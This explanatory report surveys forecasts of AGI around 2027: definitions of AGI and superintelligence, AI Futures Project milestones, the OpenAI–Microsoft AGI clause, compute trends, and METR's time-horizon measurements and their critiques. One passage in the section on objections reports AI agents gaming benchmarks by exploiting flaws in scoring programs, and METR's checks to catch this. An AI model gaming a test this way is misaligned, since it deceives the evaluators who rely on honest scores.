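# Forecasts of AGI around 2027, and the argument that superintelligence comes before AGI

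## What "AGI by 2027" means, and the milestones on the way to superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) greatly exceeds the best humans across nearly all of them. Several companies have made AGI their explicit goal, and forecasts of its arrival range from 2027 to the second half of the century and beyond. The best-known case for the early date is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI systems take over the work of improving AI. According to Alexander's summary in Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, they pass human level in mid-2027 and reach superintelligence by early 2028.

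People who disagree about "AGI by 2027" often mean different systems by "AGI". Even when they mean the same system, one may be giving the most likely year for its arrival and the other the year by which the chance of its arrival reaches 50%. Clearing up both confusions removes much of the apparent disagreement, but far from all of it.

### Why AGI usually comes first

The term AGI goes back at least to 1997, when Mark Gubrud used it for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed and could replace human intelligence in nearly any industrial or military operation. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists his definition alongside about a dozen related ones, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect that thinks far better than people do in "virtually all domains of interest".

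Bostrom's definition of superintelligence includes generality. A system that beats people by a wide margin in virtually all domains also matches them in those domains, so it meets the ordinary definition of AGI too. Under his definition, therefore, AGI can arrive before superintelligence or at the same time, but not after it.

Anyone who says that superintelligence will come *before* AGI must therefore mean AI that is far better than the best humans in some important domains and worse than ordinary people in others. This can be called "narrow superintelligence", and its most modest form has existed for years. AlphaGo plays Go better than any person, and AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins better than any person. The Google DeepMind paper *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) excludes both from ASI because each is superhuman in a single domain. The claim is interesting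 only when it concerns domains like software engineering or AI research, where superhuman skill could change what happens next.

### Which humans, which tasks, at what price

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but doesn't specify which humans. Anthropic prefers the phrase "powerful AI" and told the US government in March 2025 that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes Anthropic's list of the properties these systems would have, which begins with intellectual ability at the level of Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines.

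Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind set a much lower bar, using AGI for a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. They equate this with "Competent AGI", the second of five levels in a scale that Morris and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, had proposed earlier. The levels are Emerging, Competent (50th percentile of skilled adults), Expert (90th), Virtuoso (99th) and Superhuman (better than everybody). Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and an author of *From AGI to ASI*, calls the lower bar "minimal AGI", meaning an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do.

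The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and superforecasters (people with strong records on forecasting questions), so it needed a definition of AGI that a panel could vote on. Its definition, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), includes a cost limit. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has largely stopped using the word AGI and uses its own milestones instead. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives the tests for these milestones, one of which is top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI).

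| Term and source | Whom the AI must match or beat | On which tasks | Further requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI, OpenAI's Charter | "humans" | most economically valuable work | high autonomy |
| AGI, Genewein and colleagues | the median person | most cognitive tasks | none |
| Powerful AI, Anthropic | Nobel Prize winners | most disciplines | several other properties |
| AGI, Forecasting Research Institute | the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | on commercial sale, at no more than five times the cost of human labour |
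| TED-AI, AI Futures Project | top human experts | virtually all cognitive tasks | a limit on computing power |
| ASI, AI Futures Project | the best humans, by a wide margin | virtually all cognitive tasks | none stated beyond the margin |
| ASI, Genewein and colleagues | large, well-coordinated groups of experts | virtually all tasks and domains | about ten times the speed |

The definitions in these rows differ widely. A system that did most office work as well as a typical employee would count as AGI for Genewein and colleagues, but it would fail the Forecasting Research Institute's definition if it fell short in even one occupation. Legg gives even odds of human-level AGI by 2028, while the Institute's median expert says 2050, and part of that gap comes from their different definitions.

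Under the Institute's extra requirements, superintelligence could come before AGI simply because of price or sales policy. If a company built a system that surpassed every human at everything but kept it in-house, or ran it at ten times the cost of human labour, the system would be superintelligent in Bostrom's sense but would not be AGI under the survey's rule. A footnote in the same post gives a looser wording that is stricter in one respect (better than "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks), so it is hard to be sure which bar every panelist had in mind.

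80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues that the AGI question on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, uses a definition that is both too strict and too loose. The definition includes robotics, where progress lags, so an AI that could do any remote job might not qualify. It also leaves out long projects and original scientific insight, which means an AI might meet it while still being unable to do most remote jobs.

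Genewein and colleagues don't insist on exact thresholds, because they treat AGI and ASI as regions of a continuum. Their guide is the Legg–Hutter score, which measures intelligence as an agent's average performance over all computable tasks, with more weight on the simpler ones. They don't use the score literally, since nobody can compute it. An average can be very high even when some of the scores in it are low, and they make a similar point about real systems. Because current models are already superhuman in many respects without being general enough, they expect that the first AGI "will already be superhuman on many tasks". So they set a high bar for ASI, which must reliably outdo tens of thousands of expert-level people working for ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. An AI that is at expert level in every field, but no higher, falls between their definitions of AGI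 and ASI, and they are willing to call it a form of superintelligence too.

Some critics think that no threshold for AGI is useful. An essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, written after OpenAI released its o3 model in 2025, argues that AGI is not a milestone. Unlike the goal of the Manhattan Project, it argues, AGI would be neither unmistakable when reached nor immediately world-changing. On this view, no level of capability has special significance, and economic effects take decades because businesses, workers and laws have to adapt. People can only judge afterwards whether a system was transformative.

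This argument is persuasive about the whole economy, but less so about milestones that concern one kind of work inside one kind of company. An AI developer can use its own AI in its research without waiting for hospitals and law firms to reorganise, which is roughly why the AI Futures Project defined its milestones in terms of research jobs.

### From automated coder to superintelligence

The first milestone is the automated coder (AC). The Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says an AI meets this standard if the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The *AI Futures Model* has a more exact test. An AI qualifies if it could replace every human coder at a present-day AI company, using no more than 5% of the company's computing power, and the work would go as fast as it would with human coders and no AI. This is easier to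 meet than the standard for the "superhuman coder" in the forecasts published with *AI 2027*, which had to equal a company whose coders were all as good as its best one, worked thirty times as fast and existed in thirty copies each. Any comparison of the April 2025 forecasts with those from 2026 has to allow for this change.

Next comes the superhuman AI researcher (SAR). Besides coding, AI research requires choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results, a skill the Project calls research taste. A SAR is an AC that, using 1% of the company's computing power, also has the research taste of a staff in which everyone is as good as the company's top researcher. A company would rather rely entirely on a SAR than on a team of the world's best human AI researchers working without AI.

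From that point, AI does the work of building better AI, which then does that work even better. This is called recursive self-improvement. If it is strong enough to keep progress accelerating for a time, it is usually called an intelligence explosion.

Above the SAR stands the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), which the Project defines with a small formula. Let *s* be the number of standard deviations by which someone's research ability exceeds the median researcher's. To find *s* for an AI, imagine drawing endless researchers from the process that produced the company's actual staff, look up the AI's percentile among them and convert it to standard deviations on a normal curve. The AI is a SIAR when

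*s*(SIAR) − *s*(top) = 2 × [*s*(top) − *s*(median)].

If the company's best researcher is 3 standard deviations above the median, the SIAR must be 9 standard deviations above it. On a normal curve, about one person in 10¹⁹ would be that high, so the milestone is defined, but nobody could ever find a human at that level to compare the SIAR with.

TED-AI is the first rung that requires breadth. Give the system the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, and it must be able to automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States. It need not do them all at once, but it must manage any tenth of them on half of the country's AI computing power. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) the AI Futures Project says that "AGI" in its charts means TED-AI. ASI, at the top, passes the same test at a level twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median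 professional. (The "median professional" is hypothetical as well: the Project imagines that everyone who sat the SAT, the American college entrance exam, had trained for the job.)

TED-AI requires a much broader range of abilities than SAR. An AI could run a research programme and still be poor at reading a diagram or handling a delicate negotiation, and such weaknesses might hardly slow the research. To reach TED-AI, the developer has to fix nearly all of them. The Project concedes that its model translates research ability into general ability only "very roughly", so its dates for TED-AI and ASI are less trustworthy than its dates for the AC.

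The ladder's makers place the SIAR, which is superhuman in one field, below the rung they call AGI. In that limited sense, even the forecasters most associated with 2027 expect a narrow superintelligence before AGI. Usage of the word has loosened accordingly. In November 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz saw a substantial chance of "superintelligence" in 2027, a term he applies to both SAR and TED-AI. Neither meets Bostrom's definition, since a SAR need not be broad and a TED-AI need only equal the top experts.

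### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For several years, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology depended on a definition of AGI. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", and the partnership came to include a clause that would end those rights once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the wording from year to year. The Charter's definition was too vague for a contract. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that the two companies had agreed on a different test in 2023, under which AGI would exist once OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. An accountant could apply that test, but it has little to do with cognition.

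The companies replaced the procedure in October 2025. Under the new agreement, as OpenAI (2025) described it, OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel had to verify the declaration. A good deal hung on the panel's verdict:

- OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft would continue until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until verification or through 2030, whichever came first.
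- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and the exclusive place of its Azure cloud as the host of OpenAI's programming interface, would last until AGI.

Microsoft's rights to models and products, by contrast, ran through 2032 and covered systems built after AGI.

The clause appears to no longer apply. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement in which the revenue-share payments run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI may also sell all its products through any cloud provider, which is the focus of Foley's (2026) report, *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*. Willison and The Verge both concluded that the AGI condition has gone. That is a strong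 inference, but the announcement never mentions AGI. It also does not mention the right to the research methods, which was the only right for which the 2025 terms named the panel, and the new terms do not visibly replace that right.

For a while, a declaration of AGI would have moved billions of dollars, so the two companies involved had strong reason to settle on a workable definition. They tried a profit figure, then a panel, and then apparently changed their arrangement so that they no longer needed a definition.

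### How to read a forecast

A forecaster spreads probabilities over the many years in which a milestone might arrive, but most public arguments are about a single number taken from that distribution. An invented example shows how much the choice of number matters.

| Year of arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 4% | 4% |
| 2027 | 20% | 24% |
| 2028 | 16% | 40% |
| 2029 | 13% | 53% |
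| Later or never | 47% | 100% |

If no single year after 2029 gets more than 13%, the mode (the most likely year) is 2027. The median (the date by which the chance reaches 50%) falls in 2029. The same forecaster can truthfully say both "2027 is the most likely year" and "I think there is a 76% chance that it won't happen by the end of 2027".

Forecasts of AI milestones are nearly always skewed toward later dates, because a milestone cannot arrive much sooner than now but could arrive much later. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project put his 10th percentile for the automated coder in mid-2027, his median in mid-2032 and his 90th percentile in 2085. His 90th percentile is more than 50 years after his median, while his 10th percentile is only five years before it. In a distribution this skewed, the mode, or most likely date, comes well before the median, and neither shows how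 long the tail is.

*AI 2027* is the leading example of the confusion. Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to its front page in November 2025 saying that 2027 had been their modal year at publication and that their medians were "somewhat longer". *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), also from the AI Futures Project, reports that Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when the team began drafting in January 2024 and had moved to 2028 by publication. The team considered moving the story back a year but decided against it because a rewrite would have taken a long time and changed little of substance. Lifland's median was 2031, four years after the modal year, so "somewhat longer" understates the gap in his case.

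When the Project published its new model at the end of 2025, the Guardian, the Independent and other papers reported that its forecasts had moved much later, partly because they compared the old mode with the new medians. Comparing medians with medians shows a smaller but real shift. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035.

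A forecast's conditions matter as much as the choice of number. The Forecasting Research Institute's median of 2050 assumes that a majority of its panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The panelists' median probability of that happening was 80%. Multiplying this by the 50% chance implied by the median year gives about a 40% chance by 2050, and the chance doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. These figures are rough, because medians from different people do not strictly multiply. The forecast is also about agreement among experts, which could trail the technology by some time.

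The forecasts of November 2026 depend on a different condition. After METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the AI Futures Project's forecasters all said that a SAR would likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%. Mowshowitz, who quotes the update, thinks a SAR in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not. Someone who accepts the Project's conditional forecast but also expects governments or companies to slow AI development should give a lower probability that a SAR will actually arrive in 2027.

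The update also means that 2027 is no longer only a mode for forecasters at the upper end of that range. Anyone who gives TED-AI at least a 50% chance of arriving before 2028 has a median no later than the end of 2027. Lifland's median for the SAR moved from about 2030 to 2027.

Two questions remain. How good is the evidence that AI able to take over AI research, or AGI in any of the senses above, will arrive in or near 2027? And does AGI have to come first, or could AI surpass the best humans at the work that matters most while still failing at things ordinary people find easy? These questions are separate, because a SAR could arrive in 2027 without meeting any definition of AGI in the first table.

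## Extrapolating trends in computing power, benchmark scores and length of tasks

The simplest argument for AGI by 2027 extrapolates past trends. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In its opening chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and said that believing it required only trusting straight lines on a graph. By AGI he meant AI that could fully do the job of an AI researcher or engineer. He thought such AI could also do nearly every other remote job.

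### Counting orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner measured progress in orders of magnitude, or "OOMs" (factors of ten). Training the next model with ten times the computing power adds one OOM, and so does finding an algorithm that gets the same result with a tenth of the computing power. He added the two kinds of gain to get the growth in what he called effective compute, which he estimated for the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and for the following four.

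| | GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 3.5 to 4 OOMs | 2 OOMs very likely, 3 plausible |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 to 2 OOMs | 1 to 3 OOMs, best guess 2 |
| Effective compute | 4.5 to 6 OOMs | 3 to 6 OOMs, best guess 5 |
| "Unhobbling" | from raw text predictor to chatbot | from chatbot to an agent that works like a remote colleague |

Unhobbling means removing an obvious handicap from a model that already has the underlying ability, for instance by giving it tools or letting it reason step by step before it answers. The gains are hard to express in orders of magnitude, but they can be large. On one set of METR's tasks, GPT-4's base model scored 5% and the version OpenAI released scored 20%. Further training, tools and supporting software brought the score to nearly 40%.

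Aschenbrenner likened GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. He expected effective compute to grow by about the same factor by the end of 2027 as it had between those two models, and so predicted an equally large jump in ability, to models that outperform PhDs and the best experts in a field.

His best guess of 5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) in four years is a little generous. Two trends of half an OOM a year each add up to 4, so the guess already assumes that somebody builds the larger of the two computing clusters he considered, at a cost of $100 billion or more. Inferring from OOMs that a model could do a job is less reliable. Models had become predictably better at exams as they grew, but nobody knew how many OOMs it takes to do a researcher's work, and a comparison with schoolchildren can't be used to work that out.

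His inputs have held up well, though. In early 2025 the computing power used to train leading models was still growing more than fourfold a year, or about 0.6 OOMs, and the amount needed for a given result was still falling tenfold every two years. The efficiency figure is less certain, because the leading companies no longer publish theirs. The $100 billion cluster was a rumour in 2024, and in January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a project on that scale.

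The unhobbling that Aschenbrenner predicted also happened. He had complained that the models of 2024 mostly answered without thinking first, and OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, o1, removed that limitation before the end of the year. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by October 2026 the company's coding agents were completing nearly half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

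He worried that companies would run out of text to train on. They have partly avoided this problem by having models attempt problems and training on the attempts that reach the right answer. The method works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. Progress is also easiest to measure in those fields, so the best-measured trends may be unusually fast.

In the next chapter, *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, he also allowed for a later date, because the last tenth of a researcher's job might be especially hard to automate. In that case, the models of 2026 or 2027 would be prototypes, and automated research would not speed up algorithmic progress tenfold until 2028.

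### How METR measures a time horizon

In March 2025 METR proposed measuring models by the length of the tasks they can complete, defined as the time the tasks would take a skilled person. This measures what a model can do, whereas effective compute measures what goes into it.

METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, and times them on self-contained tasks that a program can score. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR uses expert estimates or the times from its own quality checks when it has no reliable times.

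AI agents then attempt the same tasks, six times each. They tend to do worse as tasks get longer, so METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to each model's success rate against the logarithm of task length. One way to write the curve is

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and β sets how steeply *p* falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which *p* is 80%, which equals *h* divided by 4^(1/β).

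An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. Writer Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts its 80% horizon at 4 hours. Those two values give a β of about 1.

The horizon measures how long tasks take people, and AI agents usually finish them several times faster. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean the AI has an even chance at every two-hour task. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

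METR's chart plots the horizon of each leading model against its release date, on a logarithmic scale. If the points lie along a straight line, the horizon is growing exponentially, and the slope of the line gives the doubling time. Most of the values below come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The value for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is from Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025), and the one for Mythos Preview is from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

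| Model | Date | 50% time horizon (confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 59 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (5 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | March 2026 | at least 16 hours (8.5 to 55) |

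The estimated doubling time depends on the date from which the trend is measured. METR's 2025 paper found that, across models going back to 2019, the length of tasks AI can complete doubled about every seven months (207 days). If that trend continues, sometime between late 2028 and early 2031 AI would be able to complete tasks that take a person a work-month (167 hours).

Models released since 2024 have improved faster than earlier ones. METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January, raising the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, so changing the tasks alone made progress look about a fifth faster. Later that year, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic both estimated a doubling time of about four months.

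The table fits any of the faster figures, depending on which rows are compared. From GPT-4 to Mythos Preview, the horizon grew about 240-fold in three years, or doubled every 4.6 months. From GPT-5 to Mythos Preview, it doubled about every three months, but that comparison covers only seven months and relies on two noisy measurements.

### From 16 hours to a month or a year of work

If the 50% horizon was 16 hours in March 2026, a work-month of about 167 hours was about 3.4 doublings away, and a work-year of 2,000 hours was about 7. At 80% reliability, the starting point is 4 hours, which adds two doublings in each case.

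| Doubling time | Work-month at 50% | Work-year at 50% | Work-month at 80% | Work-year at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 | July 2027 | May 2028 |
| 4 months | May 2027 | July 2028 | end of 2027 | March 2029 |
| 207 days | February 2028 | February 2030 | April 2029 | April 2031 |

Five of these twelve dates fall in 2027, and the others run from early 2028 to 2031. If AI could take over AI research once it completes half of month-long software projects, either of the faster rates gives 2027. If it would first have to complete four-fifths of year-long projects, the earliest date is in 2028. The data can help a little in choosing a row, but they can't settle which column matters, because that depends on what research requires.

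The starting point is uncertain too. If the length of task that AI can complete half the time doubles every four months, extrapolating from the two ends of Mythos Preview's confidence interval gives a range of September 2026 to August 2027 for tasks that take a person a month of work, and late 2027 to late 2028 for tasks that take a year.

A later estimate suggests a slower pace. Naam cites a chart by Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, showing that the most powerful models available in autumn 2026 could complete tasks 30 to 40 hours long. If that is a 50% horizon, it had doubled roughly once since March, which is close to the bottom row of the table. This is weak evidence against the 89-day rate, because Todd used Anthropic's internal index of capabilities rather than timed tasks.

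### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR's tasks are mostly about software. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by the research organisation Epoch AI, is broader and combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The top score was about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Growth sped up in 2024 and has been steady since. Epoch AI estimates it at 14 points a year from September 2024, and the rise from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra works out to about 16 points a year.

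The ECI can also be used to check the doubling time. Naam reports that among the models METR has measured, each doubling of the 80% horizon went with a rise of about five ECI points. At 14 to 16 points a year, that implies about three doublings a year, or one every four months. This supports the middle row of the table, but less than it seems to, because the five-point rule comes from models METR had already tested and may not hold for stronger ones.

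The index is no better than the time horizon for predicting when AGI will arrive, because its points have no meaning outside the scale and no score corresponds to being able to do a job.

Whether progress has accelerated also depends on which models one counts. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could look like a steady trend with one step up at Mythos. But when METR included models that Anthropic had not released, it estimated that Anthropic's progress on its internal version of the index had been about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Naam replies that much of the publicly visible acceleration came from Anthropic catching up with its competitors, which can happen without the whole field speeding up.

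### Objections to the time horizon

Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert. At six attempts per task, that leaves about 30 runs to distinguish a model that can do 16-hour tasks from one that can do 50-hour tasks. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and David Rein of METR has warned that the numbers are "extremely noisy". In a progress report for February 2026, METR (2026) acknowledged that even the enlarged set of tasks was nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do almost all of it.

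The obvious remedy is longer tasks, and METR added some in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new results, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes the new tasks as far longer and more open-ended than the old ones. METR found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

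METR has also tried a measure in money, the "expenditure horizon". The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes it as the budget at which spending on an AI or on a human expert yields the same improvement. Below that budget, the AI is cheaper. METR tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where human contributors needed about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5's apparent gains were random noise, while the later GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real gains of about 1% and 1.5%. These gains are small, but the models started from a record that people had already improved many times.

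Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR measured human completion times on a very small, biased sample of people from its own circles. If those people were slow, every time horizon METR reports is too long.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), finds that an error in the human completion times as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because if all the human times are wrong by the same factor, the line on the logarithmic chart moves up or down but keeps its slope. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at four months per doubling it shifts a forecast by about five months.

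ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the error would vary with task length, and the slope would change too.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds a different problem with the scale. Tasks that take people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so a model that gets better at one end of that range soon masters the other. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. This probably explains some of the rapid growth between GPT-4 and o1. It can't explain the later growth, since the horizon was already about one hour in February 2025 and reached at least 16 hours in March 2026, at least four doublings in 13 months.

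An agent can cheat by getting a high score without doing the task, for example by exploiting a mistake in the scoring program. METR searches for such runs automatically, has several people review the suspicious ones and rescores them where necessary. In January 2026 it also changed or removed tasks that were easy to cheat on. These checks probably catch most of the cheating among hundreds of short tasks, but there are only five very long tasks, so one wrong decision about a task affects a fifth of the evidence at that length.

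The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low standard, and that a graph built on it can't show that AI is reliable. He has a point. If a model's success rate follows a logistic curve with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 4 hours, its 95% horizon is about 50 minutes and its 99% horizon is about 10 minutes.

METR replies that its 50% and 80% trends are very similar, so it expects similar trends at higher levels of reliability. If so, demanding more reliability only delays the date. The delay could be long, because going from 10 minutes back up to 16 hours takes 6.6 doublings, or more than two years at four months each. METR also says that it can't measure a 99% horizon accurately, since that would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few broken ones would spoil the result. How much reliability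 AI research needs depends partly on whether agents notice when their experiments fail, since an unnoticed failure does far more harm than one the agent catches.

METR's tasks have clear instructions, and a program can score the results. Witkin points out that they also involve no other agents to work with or compete against, few limits on resources and few penalties for mistakes. METR agrees with much of this. It likens its human times to those of a new hire or a freelancer who doesn't know the project. It has also found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result.

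The forecasters again answer that this delays the date without changing the trend. METR later found similar exponential growth in other fields, although the horizons differed greatly between fields. An expert who knows a project may need only a tenth of the time that METR's contractors take. Allowing for that adds 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months at four months per doubling.

This answer works only if untidy work improves at the same rate as tidy work. Naam compares METR's trend with companies' records of their own research tasks and finds a gap that is more than tenfold and growing. METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgment. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. In another, scoring philosophical arguments, the models did worse than people. A success rate of zero gives no trend to extrapolate. It could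 rise quickly once it starts to rise, as many scores have, but the trend in coding tasks doesn't show when that will happen.

The mildest interpretation is that the time horizon never measured progress towards AGI. Soon after METR's paper came out, Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued that the paper didn't support AGI within five years and was, if anything, evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. The second claim has held up poorly, since the horizon has grown much faster than the seven-month doubling trend implied. The first still holds for AGI in the broad sense, but a test made of coding tasks is much more relevant to the narrower milestone of automated coding.

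*AI 2027* predicted that the length of tasks AI can complete would grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. One reason is that a person who can run a one-year project already has most of the skills needed for a two-year one, so later doublings may require less new ability. AI that speeds up AI research would also shorten the doubling time.

Small changes in the doubling time can shift the forecast by months. If the next doubling takes four months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the last, AI reaches the 50% work-year after about 21 months, in December 2027 instead of July 2028. In principle, the horizon would become infinite 40 months from the start, because the series 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … adds up to 40. If each doubling takes 10% longer than the last, AI reaches the work-year in May 2029.

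METR compared possible curve shapes using models released up to March 2025. An exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date. METR also rejects a curve that levels off, because growth hasn't visibly slowed and the ceiling can't be estimated from the data. The faster pace since 2024 fits growth slightly faster than exponential and a one-off switch to a steeper exponential equally well, and the latest measurements are too noisy to distinguish the two yet.

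### Money, chips and power

All these trends depend on companies using far more computing power every year. The computing power used to train leading models has grown more than fourfold a year, while the best chips have improved by about 35% a year. Companies have to make up the difference by using about three times as many chips each year, or by running them for longer.

Spending on training can't triple every year for long. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, projected that a model as far beyond GPT-4 as GPT-4 was beyond GPT-2 would cost about $10 billion to train. Tripling that every year gives $90 billion after two years and about $800 billion after four. Google, Microsoft and Meta were each making roughly $50 billion to $100 billion a year in profit in early 2025, so they could afford $10 billion but would struggle with $90 billion, and no company could pay $800 billion out of profits.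 Factories would also have to produce the chips. More chips need more electricity, though by less if newer chips do more work per watt, and power stations and grid connections take years to build.

Another source of growth may run out sooner. Much of the progress since 2024 came from reinforcement learning, in which models practise on problems with checkable answers. Companies spent very little on it at first. The reinforcement-learning stage of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, probably cost only about $1 million, so a large company could spend a thousand times as much almost at once. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the total budget, spending on it can grow only as fast as the budget does. The doubling time would then lengthen from 89 days.

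How much this matters depends on what has driven progress. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. If they are right, progress should slow when spending does, unless algorithms improve faster to compensate.

Forecasters who favour 2027 mostly accept that these limits exist but think they come too late to affect the date. Aschenbrenner thought the investments needed up to the end of 2027 were already under way, and he titled an addendum to his chapter "It's this decade or bust". On this view, the chance of reaching AGI in any one year is unusually high until about 2030, while computing power is still growing rapidly, and drops afterwards. If 2030 passes without AGI, someone who holds this view should expect it to take much longer, possibly decades.

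## Measurements of AI's effect on research inside AI companies

Most forecasts that predict AGI around 2027 assume that AI will speed up AI research. Trends in benchmark scores can't show whether this has started, because scores can also rise faster for other reasons, such as higher spending. AI companies have better evidence, since they know how their researchers work and how good their unreleased models are.

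For most of 2026, the public had only the companies' own accounts of how much AI was speeding up their research. On 5 November, METR published an independent study of Anthropic and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. OpenAI and Google also released records of how often their AI agents complete real tasks, and these suggest a much smaller effect.

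### More code, more output and faster progress

A large gain in one part of research can become a small gain overall. Suppose, as an invented example, that researchers at an AI company spend 40% of their time writing code and 60% on other work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. AI then lets them write code eight times as fast. If they still spend 40% of the week coding, they produce eight times as much code but don't finish any more projects, because every project also needs the other work. To finish more, they have to move most of the saved time to that other work. The coding for a week's projects now takes 5% of a week, so the projects take 65% of a week in all. The researchers can therefore finish 1/0.65, or about 1.5 times, as many.

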